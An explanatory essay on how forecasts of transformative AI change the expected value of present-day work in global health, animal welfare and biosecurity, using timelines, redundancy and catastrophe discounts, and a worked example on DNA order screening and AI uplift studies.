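# How expected AI progress changes the value of work done today

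## What does it mean for expected AI progress to change the value of work done today?

Expected AI progress changes the value of present-day work when the prospect of much more capable AI makes a project worth more or less than it would otherwise be. Present-day work here means any project, research, advocacy or policy effort done now to improve the world, such as distributing mosquito nets, campaigning for better conditions on poultry farms or studying a neglected disease. The benefits often take years or decades to arrive, so the value of the work depends on what else happens in the meantime, whether or not it involves AI. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site on how to do the most good with limited resources, gives the example of a meteor on course for the Earth. If humanity had only a few years left, work on climate change would be worth less.

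Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy, science and politics about as much as the industrial revolution did. The AI transition is the period, which may be short or long, in which companies develop such AI and it spreads. A project can lose value because later AI might solve the problem it addresses anyway, or because a catastrophe might erase its benefits. It can gain value because AI might make the problem worse, or because AI might greatly extend the effects of a decision made now.

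Some people who fund work outside AI think their colleagues have been slow to recognize this. Conrad (2026), who funds alternatives to animal meat, makes this case in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*. He writes that funders are preparing eagerly for the donations that a boom in AI wealth might bring, but doing much less about the chance that AI will change the basic facts of their own fields. He says he wrote the piece quickly and was about 70% confident in some version of the claim.

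### Expected value, marginal value and counterfactual impact

The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. Suppose five people campaign for a law that would make a city replace its lead water pipes, which would benefit 10,000 residents. With the campaign, the law has a 30% chance of passing, so the expected number of residents who benefit is 0.30 × 10,000, or 3,000.

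If the law would have had a 10% chance of passing without the campaign, an expected 1,000 residents would have benefited anyway. The campaign's counterfactual impact is the difference between the expected number of residents who benefit with it and without it, which is 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000.

Marginal value is the extra good done by one more unit of work, given all the work that will be done anyway. If a sixth person would raise the campaign's chance of success from 30% to 32% by joining, her marginal value is 200 residents. The five existing campaigners average 400 residents each, so she would overestimate her value by a factor of two if she used the average. Most real choices, such as whether to make one more grant or hire one more researcher, depend on marginal value.

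Suppose there is an even chance that a cheap filter will come onto the market just before the law takes effect and make the old pipes harmless. The sixth campaigner's expected contribution drops from 200 residents to 100, though she is as good at campaigning as before. If there is instead an even chance that the city will switch to more corrosive water, which would double the number of people the old pipes harm, her expected contribution rises to 300. Expected AI progress affects projects in the same way, by changing the world in which their results will arrive, including what would have happened without them.

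### Benefits before and after transformative AI

How exposed a project is to AI progress depends mostly on when its benefits arrive. They can be split into N, the benefits that arrive before transformative AI, and L, the benefits that would arrive later if AI changed nothing. AI can destroy or enlarge L, but it can do little to N because those benefits will already have arrived.

Suppose two projects cost the same. One distributes mosquito nets, which last about three years and provide 30 units of benefit a year by preventing malaria, for a total of 90. The other breeds a drought-tolerant crop, which gives farmers no benefit for eight years and then 10 units a year for twenty years, for a total of 200. (The figures are invented.) Without AI, the crop provides more than twice the benefit. The table splits the benefits of both projects for three possible AI arrival dates.

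| Transformative AI arrives after | Nets: N | Nets: L | Crop: N | Crop: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 60 | 30 | 0 | 200 |
| 10 years | 90 | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| 24 years | 90 | 0 | 160 | 40 |

In the harshest case, AI wipes out all the benefits in the L columns, perhaps by designing a better crop within weeks. If that happens after two years, the nets have delivered 60 units and the crop nothing. If it happens after 24 years, the crop has delivered 160 units, far more than the nets. If AI instead doubled the later benefits, say by helping farmers get twice as much out of the new variety, the crop would be worth 400 units on the two-year timeline and the nets 120. So AI's early arrival can make the slow project worthless or make it the best option, while the fast project's value changes much less in either case.

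The split between N and L depends on when AI changes conditions in the project's own field. This may happen long after a laboratory has the capability, because regulators have to approve products, companies have to build factories, and farmers have to learn about new seed. The split also depends on what one counts. Nearly all the value of bed nets falls in N if one counts episodes of malaria prevented, but most of the value of saving a two-year-old's life falls in L if one counts years of life, because the child will live most of those years decades from now.

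Expected AI progress can affect two kinds of work differently even when they are in the same field and most of the benefits of both come late. Conrad's example is cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells. He argues that if AI speeds up the science, policy and regulatory advocacy looks better than it did, because the rules become the obstacle once the technology works. Laboratory research on the same product would presumably look worse.

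### Undercutting and outweighing

The claim that AI makes other work pointless can mean two things. Undercutting means that expected AI progress lowers the value of a project itself, because its benefits become redundant or are lost. Outweighing means that a project keeps its value but another project, often one on AI, is worth more. Suppose a programme is worth 100 units. If its value falls to 20 because AI will probably do the job, AI progress has undercut it. If it still yields 100 units but an AI safety project yields 500, the safety project only outweighs it.

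The difference matters to a foundation whose charter limits it to animal welfare. It can ignore the AI safety project, which it could not fund anyway, but it has to respond to the news that half of its own grants will come to nothing. The same difference came up in the discussion under Conrad's post. A commenter found it strange to move a long way towards early arrival dates without asking whether to leave for work on AI. Conrad agreed that people should ask, but said he was writing for those who will stay. He thought most would stay, partly because they know their own field and would make worse AI grantmakers than people with years of experience in AI non-profits.

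Hayley Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, put the question in its present form when they asked whether short AI timelines make other cause areas (broad fields of charitable work, such as global health) useless. They addressed an extreme version of undercutting, the view that coming AI leaves work in other fields with next to no value. They set aside whether AI projects outweigh that work by being more valuable. In the later discussion, Clatterbuck conceded that their question would hardly matter if other projects were "never undercut but always outweighed", but she doubted that this holds in general.

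Clatterbuck's most useful reply concerned a milder view, that AI cuts the value of other work by some large fraction. She accepted that the chance of AI solving a problem can "take chunks out of" the expected value of many projects. But she rejected a flat discount of, for instance, 50%, because AI might also make the problem worse or raise the stakes of decisions made now. Both possibilities increase the value of current projects, an effect called amplification. One of her examples is making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons. At present that is a good bet but not a great one, since would-be attackers are mainly held back by lack of knowledge. If AI supplies the knowledge, control over the ingredients becomes far more valuable.

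A sceptic could reply that if a project was chosen without AI in mind, it would take luck for AI to make it more valuable. That seems fair as a general presumption, but it is weaker where AI worsens the problem the project addresses, as with the weapon ingredients, because the link there doesn't depend on luck. Clatterbuck gave examples but didn't estimate how often amplification occurs, so her reply shows that a flat discount can be too large or too small, but not by how much.

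### How far forecasts of AI differ

The table above gives three arrival dates because informed people disagree that widely. Estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability are called timelines. The level matters because forecasters often give dates for different things.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI development, gives some of the earliest dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, forecasts when AI will reach the level of an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians were late 2029 and early 2032.

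Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported slightly earlier dates again in August and included a simple method for estimating such dates. The method starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put it at 2, meaning engineers work twice as fast. He assumed that the gain over unaided work (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date in the spring of 2028.

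The answer depends on the starting figure, and the evidence for that is poor. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4, while METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 and warned that its method probably understated the effect. The same calculation gives autumn 2027 with a starting uplift of 4 and spring 2029 with 1.2. Kokotajlo's own starting figure would give early 2030 if the doubling time were ten months. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that governments might impose.

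The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later forecasts, from an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system counts as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it does come, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures together gives a rough estimate of about a 20% chance by 2039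 and 40% by 2050.

The gap is partly due to definitions. An AI that replaces programmers at one company could exist for years before one that beats nearly all lawyers, accountants and architects at an acceptable price. The same survey also suggests that AI could have large effects before AGI. The experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would reach the two highest levels in a ranking of technologies, which include agriculture and the rise of humans. An impact on the scale of the industrial revolution plausibly ranks near those levels, so the panel probably expects transformative AI before AGI.

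Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, which has sharpened since. On 5 November, METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models themselves, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, with AI rapidly improving AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research that year somewhat below 50%, and warns against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027, or only if they don't.

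Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the evidence behind the early dates. He argues that test scores overstate AI's abilities because tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He says that inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. The panel's own short-term record counts against the later dates. Its experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success on METR's test, but METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That is a reason to suspect that the panel underestimates the pace of progress on coding tests, but a much weaker reason to move its date for AGI earlier, because AGI covers every desk job.

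Forecasters also change their predictions a good deal. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A plan based on any forecaster's current median could be outdated within a few months.

A safer approach is to spread probability over several dates and work out a project's value under each. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* applies this approach to choosing which timeline to plan for, weighing how likely each one is against how much one could achieve within it. We can do the same with the nets and the crop, again on the harsh assumption that AI wipes out all later benefits. Someone who gives 40% to AI arriving after two years, 30% to ten years and 30% to 24 years should expect 78 units from the nets and 54 from the crop. Someone who gives 20%,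 30% and 50% should expect 84 from the nets and 86 from the crop. The first person would therefore fund the nets and the second would fund the crop, even though they agree on every fact about malaria and farming.

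## How much value does work lose if AI may later solve the problem?

The comparison of the nets and the crop used the worst case, in which AI wipes out every benefit that arrives after it. A fairer estimate needs the probability that benefits are lost, and it has to treat the possible causes separately because they don't threaten every project equally. AI might make the work redundant, a catastrophe might erase its results, or the world might change so much that today's plans no longer fit it. Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities examined three arguments, one based on each possibility, for the conclusion that work outside AI is now close to useless.

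### AI will solve the problem anyway

In *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, Albert (2025) writes about effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. He asks readers to suppose that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, will arrive and will be aligned, meaning that it acts in line with human values. It could then take over the work on global health, pandemics and animal welfare, and even decide which cause to fund first. Albert sees little point in spending years on problems that such an AI would probably solve, and would rather people worked on making AI safe.

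The argument is hardest to answer for slow work that consists mainly of thinking. If a team needs eight years to design a vaccine, and AI designs a better one in a week during the seventh year, the team's work will have made almost no difference.

Much other work does good in the meantime. A commenter under Albert's post pointed out that even if AI were certain to eradicate all disease in five years, many children would die of malaria before then, and donations could reduce the number. Those benefits belong to N, and later AI cannot make them redundant.

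A solution on paper also takes a lot of work to put into use. Clatterbuck and her colleagues say this work includes designing the hardware, finding the energy, collecting the data and fitting the new system to old ones. Another commenter thought that only a change of policy could fix the problem of farmland split into small plots. AI could breed better seed for those plots, but it could not merge them. If an aligned AI obeys the law, and the law blocks the best solution, people will still have to campaign for the legal change they campaign for now.

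Calling an AI "aligned" also involves an unstated assumption about whose values it would follow. An AI that reflected what most people buy and vote for today might not end factory farming and could make it more efficient. One reply to Albert argued that AI may simply extend the power of states and companies, which would then decide which problems it solves.

Albert's reasoning also applies to some of the work he wants people to do instead. He doubts that human researchers can solve alignment soon, and hopes that automated AI labour will do it. If it does, it will also make some of today's safety research redundant. Safety research has to succeed before a dangerous system is running, whereas a cure for a disease is useful whenever it comes. But that deadline is a reason to prioritise safety research only if people can finish the research in time.

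All of this makes AI less likely to replace a given piece of work, but the probability isn't necessarily low, and for the vaccine team it may be high.

### A catastrophe will erase the benefits

Misaligned AI, which pursues goals that people did not intend, could kill everyone. Saving a child from malaria or reforming a farm would then do good only until that happened. Someone who thinks building superhuman AI will most likely cause extinction has to conclude that most long-term benefits will never arrive.

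If a catastrophe has probability d of erasing a project's later benefits, their expected value falls from L to (1 − d)L. On the two-year timeline, all 200 units of the drought-tolerant crop's benefits arrive after AI. They are worth 180 if d is 10% and 20 if d is 90%, so this argument makes other work nearly useless only for people who think catastrophe is very likely. Rethink Priorities (2026) adopted the same rule when it launched a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Its model combines several moral and factual outlooks. Under an outlook with an X% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI risk falls by X%.

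Clatterbuck and her colleagues reply that nuclear war poses the same problem, yet few people think we should stop all other work until we have prevented it. They cite *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk over the next hundred years of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He put the risk at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI, though he has since adjusted the figures slightly. In the formula, these risks would reduce the later value of other work by 0.1% and 10%. By his estimates the threat from AI is a hundred times greater, but most of the value would still remain.

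For a particular project, d should cover any disaster that would erase the project's benefits in the years when they would arrive. Neither figure quite matches that. Both cover a century, and a catastrophe in the eightieth year would come too late to affect a crop that farmers grow for twenty years. Some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent tyranny, would also leave people alive to enjoy better food and health, while a war or an economic collapse could ruin a health programme without being an existential catastrophe.

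Extinction would affect all slow projects alike, so the risk of it gives a funder little reason to prefer one slow project to another, though it does favour fast projects over slow ones. The risk also gives people a reason to move into AI safety, mainly because safety work may seem more valuable than their current work, since their current work loses little of its value. For a campaigner who puts the probability of extinction, d, at 10%, the risk reduces the expected later value of her present work by only a tenth.

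### Everything will change, so it is better to wait

Even if AI neither solves the world's main problems nor causes a disaster, it may still change what things cost, which options exist, which problems are most urgent, what governments will accept and even the values by which people judge the results. Plans made today could suit that world badly. On this argument, people should save money, keep their options open and choose projects once the effects of AI are clearer.

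One reply from Clatterbuck and her colleagues is that someone with no idea how AI will affect a cause should expect the good and bad possibilities to cancel out, which would leave the current plan as the best guess. But this leaves out what people could learn by waiting. Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects, each worth 100 units today, and AI will double the value of one and destroy the value of the other. She can expect 100 units if she picks now, but she gets 200 if she waits until she knows which project gained. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces those 200 units by more than half.

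A field that stops work for several years to see what AI changes will often lose its experts, and then nobody is left who can use the new information. Some knowledge will also keep its value. AI may change which campaigns against poultry companies are worth running, but it probably won't change whether chickens can suffer, and people who already know what causes their suffering could react faster. Clatterbuck and her colleagues add that people in every field nearly always know more if they wait, so anyone who argues for waiting needs a reason to stop at some point. The same argument would also count against working on AI policy now, because AI systems and the laws around them will look different in a few years too.

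Money is easier to keep than expertise, so the case for waiting is stronger for donors than for researchers. Rethink Priorities partly accepts that case in its *Frequently asked questions*, written for donors to its fund. The organisation thinks AI could plausibly become transformative within the coming decade, which could bring very high investment returns and new things to fund. It suggests that donors who care only about expected value should consider saving a decent share of their money. But markets can crash, governments can seize profits, donors can lose their motivation, and if many people save, each dollar will do less good when they all spend. Rethink Priorities advises giving at least 2–8% over the whole period before transformative AI, and more now for anyone who worries about AI safety or thinks such AI is unlikely within ten years.

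The case for waiting also depends on the AI transition having a clear end. Clatterbuck and her colleagues think the transition may be a long series of separate changes that reach different fields at different times. They cite Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that one of three things would happen before the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or a single world government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of them happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional armies continued to matter. The example is a useful warning but weak evidence, because it is only one forecast and nobody would be here to discuss it if human life had ended.

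### From a probability to a discount

The chance that later AI will make a project redundant discounts its later benefits in the same way as the chance of catastrophe. With probability q, AI does the job anyway and the project's later benefits, L, add nothing; otherwise they count in full. Their expected value is therefore about (1 − q)L, and the whole project is worth about N + (1 − q)L.

If AI arrives after ten years, the crop has an N of 20 and an L of 180. It is worth 110 units if q is 50% and 38 if q is 90%. The nets are worth 90 whatever q is, because all their benefits arrive before AI does. The crop is therefore the better choice if q is below about 61%. A funder can often decide without knowing q exactly, because she only needs to know whether q is above or below such a threshold.

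Catastrophe and redundancy can both be possible. The simplest approach is to estimate q assuming no catastrophe happens, then apply both discounts, which leaves (1 − d)(1 − q)L. If d is 10% and q is 50%, 45% of the later value remains.

Ord calculated the same discount for research on AI strategy, meaning research on how society should handle the AI transition. He was responding to a proposal that researchers should leave questions about the later stages of the transition to later AI, which might do more than 100 times as much work on them. He supposed a 50% chance that AI does this much work and a 50% chance that it adds no appreciable work. A researcher's contribution keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so its expected value roughly halves. If the chance of the first case is 90%, the value falls about tenfold.

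The 1% follows from the common assumption of logarithmic returns, under which every doubling of the total work on a topic adds the same amount of value. The value of an extra hour is then inversely proportional to the work already done. If AI multiplies that total by 100, an extra human hour is worth a hundredth as much. The share of value that remains is (1 − q) + q/100.

A field can use the same assumption to divide its effort among topics. It makes sense to move researchers from one topic to another until an extra hour is worth the same on both. If AI may take over one of two equally important topics, that topic should get (1 − q) times as much work as the other. The table shows the result for 100 researchers.

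| Chance of massive AI help on topic A (q) | Value left in an extra hour on A | Researchers on A | Researchers on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 33 | 67 |
| 90% | 10.9% | 9 | 91 |
| 99% | 2.0% | 1 | 99 |

Ord concluded that the prospect of AI help should affect what people work on but shouldn't rule out whole topics. The projects open to one person differ greatly in value, and it isn't rare for the best project in one category to be more than twice as good as the best in another. In that case, the person should stay with the better project even if the prospect of AI help halves its value. If it reduced the value by 90%, the project would need to be more than nine times as good, which must be much rarer.

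Ord noted that considering only no help or overwhelming help might have affected his result. The same method works for intermediate cases. If the total amount of work is equally likely to stay the same, grow tenfold or grow a hundredfold, an extra hour keeps on average (100% + 10% + 1%) / 3, or 37%, of its value. That is less than in Ord's 50% case, although there is still a one-in-three chance that no help comes.

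### Planning for the worlds where help doesn't come

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had helped write the proposal, agreed with Ord's arithmetic but doubted that a discount was the best way to think about the choice. A project that AI might make redundant is valuable only in scenarios where AI help doesn't come in time. He thought researchers should imagine those scenarios and ask how much they could achieve in them.

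This can change the answer a good deal. Suppose a project is worth 100 units on an ordinary estimate and q is 50%, so the formula gives 50. If help fails to come because one laboratory raced ahead without consulting anyone, outside research might go unread, and the project might be worth only 40 units in those worlds, or 20 overall. If help fails to come because AI became very good at engineering but remained poor at philosophy, people would depend on whatever human work existed. The project might then be worth 200 units in those worlds, or 100 overall, which cancels the discount.

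Cotton-Barratt expected the worlds without timely help to be significantly worse than those with it, but he was unsure in which people have more influence. He also suggested a third option, making timely help more likely. Ord accepted that looking at these worlds separately is technically correct. He found this fairly easy within a project, where a researcher can work as though no AI advice will come. He found it harder when choosing between projects.

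They disagreed about how high q can reasonably be. Ord thought it hard to be more than 90% confident that AI will do a very large amount of work on a key issue before the issue becomes critical. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the best tools. They might need the analysis earlier than they expected, because new ideas take time to spread. AI might also improve at engineering well before it improves at conceptual work.

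Cotton-Barratt thought some cases would pass 90%. He argued that if progress goes far enough beyond the point where a useful thing becomes possible, it becomes so easy that someone will very likely do it, even if nobody does it right away. Similarly, he said, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

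Small differences in probability matter a lot at this end of the scale. If q rises from 40% to 50%, a project loses about a sixth of its remaining value. If q rises from 90% to 99%, it loses about four-fifths, and forecasters have no track record for judging which of those two numbers is right. But the moon example suggests when 99% is reasonable. Nobody could reach the moon without the industry that also created the capacity to plan for it. Some questions about very advanced AI are similar, because they become urgent only after AI has become good at research. Malaria is different because it kills people now, however AI develops. Ord's limit of about 90% seems a sensible ceiling for most work outside AI, and many projects should be far below it.

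### How likely is AI to make the work redundant?

Even organisations that specialise in such comparisons have used rough guesses for this probability. When Rethink Priorities launched its fund, its model cut the cost-effectiveness of work outside AI risk by 40% to cover both catastrophe and redundancy. Marcus Davis, its chief executive, said he chose the number after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, and he described the discount as shaky. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now sets out a better approach. Each fund gets its own multiplier, which is below 1 if AI will probably make its work less cost-effective and above 1 if more, and the model handles extinction risk separately.

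Clatterbuck and her colleagues offer a tentative test to help set q for a particular project. It begins with the kinds of progress a solution needs, which may include inventing something, making it affordable, changing the law and persuading people to accept it. The more kinds of progress a solution needs, and the more independent they are of each other, the less likely it is that AI alone will deliver it.

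Suppose AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at the invention, 80% at the economics, and 50% each at the law and the culture. If the four are independent, the chance that AI succeeds at all of them is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 19%. They probably aren't independent, because a very cheap product can weaken political opposition and change people's habits. But however closely they are linked, the chance of succeeding at all four can't exceed 50%, the chance of succeeding at either of the two least likely steps.

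Treatment for HIV shows what can happen when one step fails. Scientists have developed highly effective drugs, but political changes in the United States removed much of the funding and infrastructure that brought them to patients. A better drug from an AI laboratory would not have kept the clinics open. Clatterbuck and her colleagues cite an estimate that this political failure will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030, but that figure matches a projection for American aid cuts of every kind, so HIV accounts for only part of it.

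Another part of the test is how good AI is at each kind of progress. Clatterbuck and her colleagues are most confident about invention, expect AI to help with costs, and are much less sure about politics and culture. The next part is whether opponents will also use AI. No industry profits from malaria, so nearly all AI work on the disease will go toward fighting it. The meat industry, by contrast, can use AI to defend factory farming, and authoritarian governments can use it against campaigns for democracy. Clatterbuck and her colleagues expect human work to help decide who wins such contests. That is plausible, but if both sides have vast amounts of AI labour, an extra hour of human work may make little difference, and money, legal authority and public trust might matter more.

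The test is less reliable if a funder applies it to a whole problem, because the probability that AI will solve the problem can be very different from the probability that AI will make her particular project redundant. Suppose a chemist is looking for a new HIV drug and a manager keeps a rural clinic supplied. If AI becomes excellent at designing drugs but politics stays the same, the problem remains unsolved, but the chemist's work is redundant. The manager's work isn't, and it may be worth more because there is now a better drug to deliver. Technical work can therefore become redundant even when political and cultural obstacles keep the problem unsolved. With the invented figures above, q would be about 95% for the inventor and perhaps 50% for someone working on the law.

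Some tasks depend on more than ability. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* separates the questions that AI can answer well and safely from those that people ought to answer themselves, and its author worries about mistaking either kind for the other. A community deciding what kind of school it wants may value making the decision itself, so its own discussion could still matter even if AI could give an excellent answer. Some research also needs things that intelligence can't replace. Clatterbuck and her colleagues mention counting cases of footpad dermatitis, a skin inflammation on the feet, among farmed chickens, where sending a person may remain cheaper for a while than installing sensors. They also mention experiments on people, which ethical rules limit.

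### Invention and adoption

Experience so far fits the idea that AI advances faster on some kinds of problems than on others. Clatterbuck and her colleagues note that work on AI has already won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, while the chances of AI earning a peace prize are far less clear. Part of the 2024 chemistry prize went to the developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They add that AI does best where there is a huge number of possible answers, plenty of data and a clear way to measure success. Predicting protein shapes meets all of these conditions, whereas a peace negotiation offers little data and no agreed measure of success.

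Mathematics is another favourable field. If a proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, AI can learn from huge numbers of attempts without a person marking them. Ord points out that this training, called reinforcement learning, works only for skills where success can be verified, and that companies use it heavily only for skills the AI industry cares about. He concludes that test scores have become a poorer guide to what AI can do outside the tests. Naam's objection that tests favour tidy tasks is another reason for caution about the scores. A mathematician still has to read any proof that can't be checked automatically. If AI writes such proofs faster than people can read them, checking may become the slow step, even though mathematics needs no laboratories, factories or regulators.

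Adoption can take years even when a tool already works. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Suppose, as an illustration, that the share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take more than four and a half years to reach 50%. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, faster in the middle than at the start, in which case the share would reach 50% in a little under three and a half years.

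AI's record on invention supports a high q for work on well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. Someone planning to spend the next six years on such a problem should take seriously the chance that AI will solve it first. Success in chemistry or mathematics is much weaker evidence about whether AI can persuade a parliament.

Adoption is harder to judge, because a survey of firms can't show how long an AI-made solution to a particular problem would take to reach people. Farmers, for example, can plant a seed that AI designed without using AI themselves. A yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish a firm where a few people use a chatbot from one that has rebuilt its business around AI, so it could miss large changes inside firms. These surveys also only track the spread of systems that still need much human help. More capable AI might spread faster because it could help install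 itself, or more slowly if governments restrict it.

For a particular project, it is therefore better to estimate both when AI could find a solution and when that solution would reach the people concerned. Suppose AI designs a better crop after ten years but farmers need another six to adopt it. The older crop then delivers 80 units before it becomes redundant, instead of 20. If there is a 50% chance that AI's crop replaces it at that point, the older crop's expected value is 140 units, compared with 110 if farmers could switch at once.

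## When does a danger that AI worsens make protective work now worth more?

The chances of redundancy and catastrophe can only lower the value of a project. AI can also raise the value of protective work by making the problem worse, but only if each unit of work then prevents more harm. If AI doubled the number of burglars who try front doors, a good lock would prevent about twice as many burglaries. If AI instead taught extra burglars to come in through the roof, burglary might rise just as much, but the lock would prevent none of the extra cases.

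The factor m measures this change. AI multiplies a project's later benefits, L, by m if neither redundancy nor a catastrophe removes them, so the whole project is worth N + (1 − d)(1 − q)mL. A large m can make up for a high chance that AI will later solve the problem. If m is 5 and d is zero, AI raises the value of the later benefits as long as q is below 80%. Some dangers may also grow well before transformative AI arrives, which would increase part of N.

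### A chain of necessary steps

Suppose an attack needs someone who intends to carry it out, knows how, and can get the materials. For illustration, say that in any year there is a 10% chance that someone has the intent, a 2% chance that this person knows how, and a 50% chance that they can get the materials. The yearly risk is then 10% × 2% × 50%, or 0.1%.

A project that halves access to the materials lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points, to 0.05%. If AI then raises the chance of knowledge from 2% to 10%, the same project lowers the risk by 0.25 points. That makes the project five times as valuable, so m is 5.

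| | Knowledge at 2% | Knowledge at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk with materials at 50% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| Yearly risk with materials at 25% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| Risk that the project removes | 0.05 points | 0.25 points |

The projects that gain most protect a step that AI leaves difficult, so work on the knowledge itself doesn't gain in the same way. Suppose a team persuades journals to leave out dangerous details, which lowers the chance that someone gets the knowledge by one percentage point. That cuts the overall risk by 10% × 1% × 50%, or 0.05 percentage points, whether the chance started at 2% or at 10%, so m is 1. If AI can work out the details without the journals, the team doesn't reduce the risk at all and m is 0.

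The multiplication assumes that people who learn from AI are as good at getting materials as people who already had the knowledge. That may be wrong, because beginners usually lack the laboratory that a trained biologist has. Suppose the newcomers, who account for the rise from 2% to 10%, have only a 10% chance of getting the materials. The yearly risk is then 10% × (2% × 50% + 8% × 10%), or 0.18%. Halving everyone's access removes 0.09 percentage points, so m is 1.8 instead of 5. But more people may also try once it looks feasible, which could raise m.

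### What experts forecast for biological weapons

Clatterbuck's example of amplification was making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a very similar measure. Laboratories order custom-made DNA and RNA from specialised suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. AI may help many more people design something dangerous, but a design can't harm anyone until someone makes the physical material.

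The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They were asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

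The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. They estimated the yearly risk in that world at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers.

Together, these safeguards removed 0.85 percentage points of risk. At the risk level in the original forecast, they could have removed at most 0.3 points, so their value rose by a factor of at least 2.8. The 0.85 figure is rough because it is the difference between medians from separate questions. It also covers the whole package, including safeguards on AI models, which would have little to prevent if AI gave attackers no help. The survey summary doesn't give a separate figure for screening, but if screening accounted for only a third of the reduction, it would still remove 0.28 points, almost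 as much as eliminating the original risk.

The jump from 0.3% to 1.5% may be too large. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts were right about what such a result would mean, later forecasts should have been much higher. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after that result, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two panels had different members, and the second also counted outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars in damage. Still, the comparison suggests that the first panel overestimated how much success on a written test would raise the risk.

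### What novices achieved in a laboratory

A randomised trial has since tested whether AI's knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on tasks that mimic the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 used the internet without AI, and 77 used both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety filters for requests about such tasks were switched off.

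Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), contrasts the uncertainty about such practical help with o3's performance on written troubleshooting questions, where it beat 94% of virology experts in their own specialities.

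The result is weaker evidence against an effect than it first appears. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. As a result, so few participants completed all three that one or two lucky ones could have changed the comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

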